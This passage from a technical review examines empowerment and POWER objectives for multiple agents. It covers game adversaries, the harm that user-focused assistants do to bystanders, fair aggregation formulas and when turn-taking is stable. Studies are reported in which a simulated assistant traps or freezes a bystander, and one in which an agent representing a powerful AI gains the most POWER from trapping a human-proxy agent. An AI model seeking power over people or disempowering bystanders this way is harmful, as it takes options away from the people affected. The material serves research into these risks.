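*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) used the rule to create opponents. The adversary looked three steps ahead and weighted its own empowerment at 0.5, the player's at −0.5 and transfer at 0.1. In the well problem, these weights give a score of 0.95 for leaving B in the well and 0.10 for rescuing B.

One scenario took place on a platform surrounded by lava, which injures any character standing in it. An adversary that could only move approached the player and blocked its way. Once it could also push, it shoved the player into the lava and stood wherever the player tried to climb out.

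The experimenters then let the adversary heal the player. The adversary still pushed the player into the lava, but when the player was nearly dead, it healed the player just enough to keep it alive but too weak to get back to the platform. This left the player with hardly any options and raised the adversary's own empowerment, because it could still control the player's condition. When the experimenters lowered the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

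In another scenario, the adversary could fire distant turrets by stepping on triggers. It fired the right ones as the player passed, and stood between triggers when the player was between turrets. When the player came near, it attacked directly, unless its health was low. The weights also changed how much risk it took. With the standard weights, an adversary with a gun stayed in its own half of an arena and shot the player only if the player came in. With a weight of −1 on the player's empowerment and only 0.1 on its own, it chased the player.

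The two game studies do not isolate the effect of the sign of the player's weight, because the other weights, the lookahead and the characters' abilities also changed. Rerunning the companion's scenarios with only that sign reversed would isolate it. In the rule itself, though, a bodyguard and a jailer differ only in the sign of that weight. The transfer term is positive for both, and both may heal the player.

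Lowering another agent's empowerment need not be hostile. In their paper on creativity, Guckelsberger and colleagues give the example of a teacher who prescribes a technique so that a student will master it. They distinguish such temporary constraints from lasting ones, which can become harmful. An agent could make that distinction only if its horizon extended beyond the end of the constraint.

### Empowerment as an addition to a shared reward

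In the experiment with a speaker and a listener, van der Heiden and colleagues measured transfer empowerment, which is how much one agent's actions can influence the other's later actions. Because this influence passes through the second agent's decisions, it is high only if that agent reacts to the first. Agents that learn together often come to rely on their partners' habits and fail when those habits change, and the researchers wanted to correct this.

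Transfer empowerment measures the influence an agent could have on its partner. Social influence, a method Jaques and colleagues published in 2019, instead rewards the influence agents actually have, measured as the mutual information between their actions. An agent that has settled on the best action earns little of this reward, because an action that never varies carries no information. The reward can therefore push agents away from a good solution, whereas transfer empowerment can stay high as long as the partner would react if the action changed.

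Van der Heiden and colleagues also tried joint empowerment, the joint capacity of all the agents, as an extra reward. It needs one calculation for the whole group instead of one for each pair.

In a navigation task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without a plan for who would go where. They shared a reward for having an agent near each landmark and were penalised for collisions. The comparison again included MADDPG, along with DDPG, the learning method it is based on.

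| Method | Successful episodes (%) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| MADDPG | 80.5 | 53.3 |
| Social influence | 61.9 | 70.3 |
| With transfer empowerment | 89.9 | 43.3 |
| With joint empowerment | 95.9 | 13.3 |

In a driving task with three cars, collisions fell from 12.7% with MADDPG to 5.6% with joint empowerment at junctions, and from 31.9% to 12.4% on roads with obstacles. Van der Heiden and colleagues attribute the fall to the extra reward, which keeps the agents apart because a crowded agent has few distinguishable moves. The two agents on a row of tiles also had a higher joint capacity when they stood further apart.

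van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, returned to the speaker and listener with three new versions of the task. In the simple version, there was one symbol for each coloured landmark. The challenging version had six landmarks without colours and only five symbols, so the speaker did better to give directions than to name the target. The hard version added obstacles and hid the landmarks from the listener.

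| Method | Distance, simple | Distance, challenging | Distance, hard | Obstacle hit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| Social influence | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |
| With transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |

Transfer empowerment worsened performance in the simple task, hardly affected it in the challenging one and improved it in the hard one. The listener trained with social influence hit the fewest obstacles, but it stayed more than twice as far from the target as the others, so its low number of collisions may not reflect skill. The learning curves average only three training runs, and the differences in the challenging task are small enough to be due to chance.

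In the hard task, when the experimenters held the speaker's symbol fixed, the listener trained with transfer empowerment moved in one clear direction for each of four symbols and stood still for the fifth. The listener trained without it never chose to stand still. The extra reward had made the listener almost completely steerable, which was useful here because the two agents had the same goal. Van der Heiden and colleagues point out that empowerment does not measure whether a reaction is good.

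In all these experiments, the agents received the sum of a shared task reward and the empowerment term. With the shared reward alone, MADDPG agents still succeeded in four out of five navigation episodes. The results show that empowerment can help agents learn to cooperate when they have a common goal, but not whether it would make them cooperate without one, because the studies report no runs with only the empowerment term. The studies also did not test the agents with unfamiliar partners, although a habit of reacting should help most there.

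### Harm to a bystander

An agent that helps one person may get in another's way. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied this in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (also titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*), using a simulated user, bystander and assistant on a grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each receive a reward for reaching a goal, in some versions after fetching a key. They can stand on the goal square together, so one reaching it does not block the other. Both follow planned shortest paths and cannot move boxes. The assistant does not know their goals and learns to increase the user's empowerment.

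Yang and her co-authors computed a lower bound on the influence an agent could have, rather than the full channel capacity. In their algorithm, the agent makes one chosen move, everyone then moves at random for the rest of the horizon, and the score is the mutual information between that first move and the agent's final position.

The experiments used four assistants with different powers. One could walk around and push or pull boxes. On the example grid, it helped the user but left a box in a hallway, which trapped the bystander. The user would have done just as well if the assistant had stepped aside. The assistant never pulled the box back, because its objective did not include the bystander's options.

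A second assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It helped the user less than the first did but harmed the bystander about as much. Another had no body, so it could not block anyone by standing in the way, but it could move any box from a distance, and the bystander still lost empowerment. The last could also freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it did so more and more during training. Yang and colleagues found that the user's empowerment rose with the use of freezing, probably because a motionless bystander disturbs the user's moves less. A neighbour's pushes similarly count as noise in Shah and colleagues' formula.

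Yang and colleagues also tried replacing empowerment with the variance of the user's final states, the number of states the user could reach, or the entropy of those states. The bystander was still worse off under every objective on all four example grids.

They then created 110 variations of the first grid by moving the key and the goal. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96%). In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box. The harm therefore depended little on where the two people wanted to go.

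However, all 110 variations had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so the 96% describes only one floor plan. Yang and colleagues designed it by hand, with the user trapped in a corner and a hallway too narrow for two. They say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck and does not occur in every layout. The 96% is not an estimate of how often an assistant would harm bystanders in homes or hospitals.

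Yang and colleagues also state a general condition for disempowerment. Suppose an assistant chooses harmful trade-offs more often than a reference assistant, by at least η in total, and each costs the bystander at least δ. If the bystander's gains from everything else the assistant does are at most ε, the bystander is worse off whenever

$$\eta\,\delta > \varepsilon.$$

For example, if an assistant closes a passage two more times and each closure reduces empowerment by 0.3 bits, the loss outweighs other gains of up to 0.6 bits. The condition specifies which gains and losses to compare, but applying it still requires measuring how often a given assistant chooses such actions.

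### The sum as a remedy

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They call this sum joint empowerment and attribute it to van der Heiden and colleagues, who instead use the joint capacity. For two agents that hold still in the XOR gate, the sum is twice the joint capacity.

In the 106 layouts where the first assistant had done harm, the assistant that maximised the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference to it in the other 48%. Across all 106, raising the bystander's reward lowered the user's. In at least one layout, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

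The user's loss is puzzling, because the assistant could have helped the user without blocking the hallway or harming the bystander. Perhaps the assistant failed to learn this harmless solution, or perhaps it found situations in which the bystander gained more bits than the user lost. A search for the best possible policy on one grid would distinguish the two explanations. If a harmless solution has the highest sum, the training is at fault. If not, maximising the sum leaves the user with less than a harmless solution would.

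Yang and colleagues note that an assistant which gives up some of the user's reward to preserve others' freedom might be better for society. They leave open whose interests should count, and add that the sum becomes hard to compute with many bystanders because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

### Other ways of combining empowerments

Maximising the sum of the two climbers' empowerment left both with more empowerment on the mountain than the selfish search did, but a sum can also rise while one agent loses all of its empowerment. Giving the user's empowerment more weight makes the agent loyal to the user, but also makes such losses to others more likely. Maximising the minimum protects the agent with the least empowerment but ignores gains to the others.

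Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, look for a rule between these extremes. They list properties that a fair measure of a group's power should have and derive a formula from them. It should not matter who has which level of power, a transfer from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should raise the total, and no gain to one person should make up for certain losses to another who was equally powerful. Their formula is

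$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where I_h is the power of person h in bits and ξ sets the strength of the aversion to inequality.

Suppose an assistant can bring about one of four situations. In each, a user and a bystander can reliably choose between the following numbers of outcomes. The weighted score uses a weight of 0.8 for the user and 0.2 for the bystander.

| Situation | User's outcomes (bits) | Bystander's outcomes (bits) | Sum | Weighted | Minimum | P with ξ = 1 |
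|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 (5) | 1 (0) | 5.00 | 4.00 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 2 (1) | 32 (5) | 6.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 4 (2) | 4 (2) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 16 (4) | 3 (1.58) | 5.58 | 3.52 | 1.58 | 1.34 |

Each rule selects a different situation. The weighted score selects situation 1, where the bystander has no choice. The sum selects situation 2, where the user has two outcomes, because each doubling of anyone's options adds the same amount to the sum. The minimum selects situation 3, although in situation 4 the user would have four times as many outcomes and the bystander would have three instead of four. Heitzig and Potham's formula selects situation 4 when ξ is 1. A higher ξ brings the formula closer to the minimum, and with ξ = 3 it would also select situation 3.

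The formula penalises the loss of a person's last choice most heavily. With ξ = 1, P is 0 when two people have one bit each. If one of them drops to zero bits, P is negative however much the other gains. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives this as a reason for choosing ξ = 1, since it discourages a robot from taking away anyone's last binary choice. Maximising the plain sum would allow this whenever the other person gained more than one bit.

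Heitzig and Potham do not apply the formula to empowerment itself. They object that channel capacity does not measure whether people can achieve goals, and that it takes no account of their limited rationality. Someone who holds a hundred keys and does not know which one opens the door may have high empowerment and little power in practice. They therefore define a person's power as

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

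where C_g is roughly the probability that the person would attain goal g if they wanted to, reduced for delay. They suggest setting ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. Two goals that a person can attain for certain are then worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth 0 bits. If a person can choose with certainty between k goals, the result is log2 k, as in the table.

Heitzig and Potham's objective also covers the future, and it penalises risk and unequal power over time. They predict that a system with this objective would avoid irreversible changes and share resources fairly, but they base these predictions on analysis of simplified situations and leave scalable estimation and empirical tests to a companion paper. The formula also treats everyone alike, so an assistant cannot use it to decide how far to favour its user. Adding a weight for each person would allow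 that, but would give up the equal treatment from which they derived the formula.

All these rules assume that one agent's empowerment, measured in bits, is comparable with another's. In Klyubin and colleagues' world with the pushable box, an agent near the box had less empowerment if its sensor left out the box's position, although it could do the same things. An assistant that maximised the sum could gain more by helping the agent with the more detailed sensor, while one that maximised the minimum would first help the agent with the less detailed one. Heitzig and Potham's measure similarly depends on the list of possible goals, because a person counts as more powerful if their list divides attainable goals more finely.

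## When giving up options is a stable strategy

An assistant that maximises someone else's empowerment gives up its own options to serve that objective. For a selfish agent, giving up options for another's benefit is stable when no other strategy would give it more total empowerment over the period it cares about, assuming the other agents keep their strategies. If this holds for every agent, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

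Agents can sometimes give up options without losing anything, as when both stay out of the bathroom in Capdepuy's scenario, but that arrangement was fragile because neither agent had a reason to keep to it.

Giving up options can also leave an agent worse off now but benefit it later, when its partner gives up options in return. Whether this strategy is stable depends on how much the agent values the later benefit and whether it can rely on getting it.

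Sometimes an agent gets nothing back for the options it gives up. The pendulum agent that uses its torque to lift its neighbour would gain more empowerment for itself by lifting itself whenever it is strong enough. Such an agent will keep helping only if its objective includes the neighbour's empowerment.

### Two agents that disturb each other

Shah and colleagues did not study agents that take turns, but their formula is simple enough to work out a case by hand. Suppose each of two agents senses one number. Its own possible actions have a variance of 10, its sensor noise has a variance of 1, and the other agent's possible actions add further noise with a variance of 10h. The factor h is the squared cross-effect, which is 0 if the agents can't disturb each other and 1 if each agent's actions affect both sensors equally. When both agents act freely, each has

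$$E_{\text{free}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{10}{1 + 10h}\right) \text{ bits.}$$

At h = 1, each agent has 0.47 bits of empowerment when both act freely. If one agent gives up its actions completely, the other has ½ log2 11, or 1.73 bits. Two agents that take turns doing this therefore average 0.86 bits each, nearly twice as much. At h = 0.1, each agent has 1.29 bits when both act freely, and taking turns would reduce this by a third. The two arrangements give the same average empowerment when h is about 0.33.

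To help its partner here, an agent must make itself unable to act for a turn, for example by locking a joint or cutting the power to a motor, which leaves it with no empowerment during that turn. Standing still is not enough, because the formula counts whatever a neighbour could do as noise. In the XOR gate, by contrast, an agent that held still kept its one bit of empowerment, because Capdepuy's calculation used the partner's actual behaviour.

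Narrowing both ranges at once doesn't help. If both agents halve their variance at h = 1, each has 0.44 bits, slightly less than before, because each loses more from its own smaller range than it gains from the other's. The agents benefit only if one of them gives up its range while the other keeps its own.

In a single round, neither agent has a selfish reason to do that. If an agent keeps a range with variance p while the other keeps a range with variance q, it has

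$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{p}{1 + hq}\right) \text{ bits,}$$

which rises with p whatever q is. Using the full range is therefore always the best reply. At h = 1, an agent that is supposed to wait can raise its empowerment from 0 to 0.47 bits by acting anyway, although this takes 1.26 bits from its partner. Water-filling therefore cannot lead the agents to take turns either.

### What repetition changes

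Suppose the agents meet repeatedly and each remembers what the other did. They take turns acting, using a clock or another shared signal to tell whose turn it is. If either acts out of turn, both permanently return to acting freely.

The agent whose turn it is already uses its full range, so only the waiting agent has anything to gain by breaking the arrangement. If it waits, it gets nothing now and 1.73 bits next turn. If it acts, it gets 0.47 bits now and 0.47 bits next turn, because its partner then acts freely as well. Let δ be the weight that the agent gives to the next turn relative to the present one. Waiting is at least as good if

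$$1.73\,\delta \;\ge\; 0.47 + 0.47\,\delta,$$

so δ must be at least 0.37. Every later pair of turns repeats the same comparison, so looking further ahead doesn't change the result.

| Squared cross-effect h | Both free (bits each) | Taking turns (average bits each) | Lowest weight on the next turn that makes turns stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 0.86 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
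| 1 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.19 |

Turn-taking is easiest to sustain between agents that interfere strongly with each other. Such an agent gains little by acting out of turn, because its partner's actions mask the effects of its own, and it loses almost everything when its partner stops giving way.

A one-step maximiser gives the next turn no weight, so it breaks the arrangement at any level of interference. A longer horizon does not necessarily change this. The channel in the example has no memory, so an agent's current action affects its later empowerment only through its partner's response. Shah and colleagues' agents assume that the others do nothing, so they would not foresee that response however far ahead they looked.

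Stable mutual yielding depends on memory as much as on patience. If the agents in Capdepuy's competitive two-state channel could remember a breach and respond by resisting permanently, an agent that stopped yielding would have its average empowerment fall from 0.144 to 0.064 bits, and mutual yielding would be stable.

A stable schedule can still divide the turns unequally. At h = 1, an agent can secure 0.47 bits by acting freely, whatever its partner does. It would average the same amount if it had 27% of the turns. Agents that give later turns almost full weight could therefore sustain any schedule that gives each of them more than 27% of the turns. They could also keep acting freely forever, since that is still an equilibrium.

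### The same problem in radio

Two wireless networks in neighbouring flats face almost the same choice. *Spectrum Sharing between Wireless Networks* (2008) notes that in a single-round game, users typically have an incentive to occupy all the available spectrum. In *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands*, Etkin, Parekh and Tse (2007) analysed what changes when the game is repeated. In their model, each system has a transmitter, a receiver and limited power, which it can spread over a frequency band in any way. Each receiver treats the other systems' signals as noise, just as Shah and colleagues' agents treat each other's actions as noise.

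Spreading power evenly over the whole band is a system's best reply when all the others do the same, so full spread is always an equilibrium. It is the only one if the combined gains from the other transmitters to each receiver are smaller than the gain from the receiver's own transmitter. Etkin and colleagues give an example with two equal systems and a cross-gain of a quarter. With a power of 100 times the noise, each system achieves 2.28 bits per second per hertz at full spread and 3.83 if each keeps to its own half of the band. The difference grows without limit as power increases, because the half-band rate keeps rising while the full-spread rate never exceeds log2 5, or 2.32.

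The radios gain partly because a system that leaves half the band empty can put all its power into the other half. An agent usually can't save up torque like this. In the interference game with h = 0.25, the agents do better acting freely, with 0.97 bits each, than taking turns, with 0.86. If an agent could double its variance on its own turn, taking turns would give 1.10 bits, and the value of h above which taking turns is better would fall from 0.33 to about 0.18.

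Etkin and colleagues apply a theorem by the economist James Friedman to repeated play. It implies that any division of the band that gives every system a higher rate than full spread is an equilibrium, provided the systems weight the future heavily enough. Each system enforces the division by returning permanently to full spread after a breach. The threat is credible because full spread is itself an equilibrium, so once the others return to it, no system can do better by doing something else.

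They also prove a converse, that selfish systems never settle into an arrangement that leaves one of them permanently worse off than open competition would. Any system can guarantee itself at least its full-spread rate by spreading its power evenly, whatever the others do, so no equilibrium can give it less.

This limits what a weak system can obtain from a strong one. Etkin and colleagues compare two pairs in which one system has ten times the other's power. In the first pair, the cross-gains are equal, and the strong system achieves 2.53 bits per second per hertz at full spread, slightly more than under the division they consider fair. It would therefore not keep to that division, though it would accept one slightly more favourable to itself. In the second pair, the weak system's transmitter interferes heavily with the strong system's receiver. Full spread leaves the strong system with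 only 0.93, so the fair division is stable.

The weak system's ability to do damage protects it. If the linked pendulums work similarly, a dominant agent would have a selfish reason to let its neighbour up occasionally only if the neighbour could otherwise disturb it badly. In the very unequal pairs that Shah and colleagues simulated, the weaker agent may be unable to cause that much disturbance.

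### From radios to empowerment

Applying these theorems to empowerment is an inference, although the formulas are nearly identical. A radio's payoff is the data it sends, while an agent's empowerment is the influence it could have. Others can detect a radio that transmits in the wrong half of the band, but they can't detect that an agent is only pretending to have locked its joint until it moves, so its partner may be relying on a restriction that doesn't exist.

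Even actual movements can be hard to detect. Suppose an agent in the interference game, with h = 1, knows its own action and treats any remaining deviation of more than 2 units in its sensor as a breach. Sensor noise would cause false alarms on about 5% of its turns, and the agent would miss 45% of real breaches. If every alarm led to permanent free action, cooperation between two agents that never breached would end after 22 such turns on average.

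Milder punishments can help. Guo's *LTE in Unlicensed Spectrum* describes a rule under which operators respond to a breach by using the full spectrum for a fixed number of periods, then return to sharing. In the interference game, a single turn of free action is enough, with the same minimum weight of 0.37, because the offender loses exactly the turn it was waiting for. *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Among Repeatedly Interacting Selfish Users With Imperfect Monitoring* (2012) constructs sharing policies that selfish users have an interest in following even when they observe each other imperfectly. These policies outperform constant simultaneous transmission when interference is strong.

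The agents' needs may also change from one turn to the next. *Sharing of Unlicensed Spectrum by Strategic Operators* (2014) considers operators that lend each other spectrum when their traffic varies. It proves that this scheme can also be an equilibrium, and in its numerical results lending brings in more revenue than a fixed division of the spectrum. An equivalent for empowerment would be an agent that gives up its turn when it is in a corner, where it has few options anyway, and claims one back when it is in the open.

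The largest difference between the two problems is that Etkin and colleagues assume the same game repeats for ever, with the same gains, whereas an agent in a world with memory can use its turn to change the world. It might move out of its partner's reach and no longer need the partner's restraint, or block the partner in and no longer risk punishment. In either case, it would lose its reason to give way.

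### Concern for the other

An agent that values its partner's empowerment can give way without expecting anything in return. Suppose an agent plays the interference game only once and maximises its own empowerment plus w times its partner's. At h = 1, giving way to a partner that acts freely reduces the agent's empowerment by 0.47 bits and raises the partner's by 1.26 bits, so the agent gives way if w is above 0.37. The threshold is the same in repeated play because the agent gives up the same 0.47 bits, and the 1.26 bits go to the agent itself one turn later instead of to its partner now.

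If both agents have a w above 0.37, there are two equilibria, with a different agent giving way alone in each. Concern alone does not determine which agent gives way, so they still need a signal or a convention to choose.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* provides the closest simulation. Two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, and a parameter λ sets how much weight each gives to the other's outcomes. The results are averages over 20 runs in which both agents had the same λ. They mostly defected when λ was low, but both cooperated in half of the rounds when it was near 0.40 and in more than 80% when it was 0.50. The similarity between 0.40 and 0.37 is a coincidence, because the payoffs and decision rules differ. The simulation shows that repetition alone need not produce cooperation, and that a moderate increase in concern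 for the other agent can change behaviour abruptly.

Shah and colleagues compare their altruistic pendulum to ants that carry a load together. The ants arrange themselves so that an ant that briefly knows the way can redirect the whole group, which lets them get through a labyrinth that no single ant could solve. The carriers give up control of the direction, but the load reaches a nest they all share, so they are closer to agents with a common objective than to a helper that gets nothing back.

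### No direct test with empowerment

No published study appears to have put empowerment maximisers into a repeated game where they can respond to each other's past behaviour. The artificial evolution that Salge and colleagues describe served only to find highly empowered behaviour. To test stability, an experimenter would have to mix agents that give up options with agents that don't, and let the more empowered kind multiply.

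*A Constrained Evolutionary Gaussian Multiple Access Channel Game* (2011) sets up this kind of contest for a communication channel. A population of users chooses transmission rates, and a user earns nothing if their combined rates exceed what the channel can carry. The paper uses evolutionarily stable strategies, a stricter form of equilibrium, to study which rates last. The payoff is again the rate a user achieves, not the user's empowerment.

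The interference game suggests what a test with empowerment might find. Suppose agents meet in random pairs at h = 1, and each pair has a 90% chance of continuing after each turn, so encounters last ten turns on average. Some agents always act freely. Others take turns, but if the other agent acts out of turn, they act freely for the rest of the encounter. Chance decides whose turn comes first. A lone turn-taker does slightly worse than the agents around it, because it wastes the first turn waiting in half of its encounters. Two turn-takers have 8.65 bits each over an encounter, compared with 4.66 for two free actors. Turn-takers therefore increase if they start above about 6.5% of the population and decline if they start below that.

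So turn-taking could be stable in such a population even if it never arises from agents that all act freely. A few turn-takers could spread more easily if they met each other more often than by chance, for example because offspring stay close to their parents on a grid.

### Is option value scarce?

Agents have less reason to give way if one agent's options always come at another's expense. Research on a related measure, POWER, has examined this directly. Alex Turner and his co-authors define an agent's POWER as the reward it could obtain on average if its goal were drawn at random:

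$$\text{POWER} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\max_a r(a)\right].$$

The maximum is over the agent's possible actions, and the average is over the possible reward functions r. The capitals distinguish the measure from power in the everyday sense.

midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended it to several agents. These are the user names of Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner. In their version, an agent's POWER is the average reward it could obtain by responding as well as possible to the strategies that the others actually follow.

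In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total. Stavrianos proves that the players' summed POWER is never below that total, and equals it only if they are in a Nash equilibrium. The proof compares the reward each player could get with the reward it does get. The rewards they do get add up to the total, and a player could get more only if its current strategy is not a best reply.

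In a game with two coins, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins 1 point if the coins match, and the other wins 1 point if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins every time and has a POWER of 1. The second player could win every time by switching to tails, so it also has a POWER of 1, and their POWER sums to 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect to win more than half the time, so each has a POWER of 1/2 and the sum falls to 1.

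The players' total POWER falls because they stop leaving openings for each other, even though the rewards add up to 1 in both cases. Stavrianos uses the term "power-scarcity" for the general tendency for one player's gain in POWER to come at another's expense, and suggests that it becomes stronger as agents get better at taking their opportunities. But the theorem covers only players with directly opposed interests.

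When players have identical rewards, Stavrianos only suspects that each has as much POWER as possible. This can't be true of every equilibrium. Suppose both players get 2 points if both choose right, 1 point if both choose left, and nothing otherwise. If both choose left, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium and each has a POWER of 1, although 2 is possible. Capdepuy's agents could get stuck in the same way when both wanted the environment in the same state.

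### Two agents in a maze

Agents can also have unrelated goals, rather than opposed or identical ones. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) simulated two such agents in a maze of 31 cells. The first agent represented a human and learned the best behaviour for each of many random goals in a fixed environment. The second represented a powerful AI system and then learned its own best behaviour against the first agent's, which no longer changed. Harris and simonsdsuo computed both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and measured the correlation between the two values.

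| How far ahead the agents look | Correlation if they can share a cell | Correlation if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Short (each later step weighted at 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (each later step weighted at 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All the correlations were negative, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, although their goals were unrelated. When the agents could no longer share a cell, the conflict between short-sighted agents became milder, because each lost options when the other stood right next to it and so both had reason to keep apart. The conflict between far-sighted agents became worse. The second agent had its highest POWER in positions from which it could trap the first in a dead-end corridor. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that this advantage appeared rather suddenly when they raised the weight on later steps above 0.9, though they call this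 observation anecdotal.

The first agent in this design could not respond to the second by learning to avoid the corridor, offering to take turns or retaliating. The simulation therefore shows how the positions that are good for a fixed agent conflict with those that are good for an agent exploiting it. It doesn't test whether two adaptable agents could agree to give each other room. A negative correlation also doesn't mean that the total value is fixed, because some positions may still be better for both agents.

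### Why the results do not carry over

The two measures can give different results for the same maze. In the simulation, each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions, so one could spoil the other's plans without touching it. If the agents could share cells and each sensed only its own position, neither would affect the other's empowerment. The correlation between their empowerment values over all pairs of positions would then be zero, whereas Harris and simonsdsuo found correlations of −0.54 and −0.32 for POWER. If the agents could not share a cell, short-sighted empowerment maximisers would lose options by standing next to each other, as the two agents on a row of tiles did.

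Extra options also affect POWER and empowerment differently. If an agent can choose freely among k outcomes, and the reward for each is a random number between 0 and 1, its POWER is k/(k + 1). Going from 16 outcomes to 32 raises POWER from 0.94 to 0.97 and empowerment by one bit, as every doubling does. An agent with many options therefore loses very little POWER by giving up half of them, but still loses one bit of empowerment.

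The agents' total empowerment is not constant. In the interference game at h = 1, the two agents have a total of 0.93 bits when both act freely and 1.73 bits when they take turns. At h = 0.1, they have 2.58 bits when both act freely and still 1.73 bits when they take turns. Acting freely is the one-shot equilibrium in both cases, but it gives the lower total at h = 1 and the higher total at h = 0.1. The strength of the interference between agents therefore determines whether empowerment is scarce in a shared world, and so whether selfish agents could gain by rationing it.
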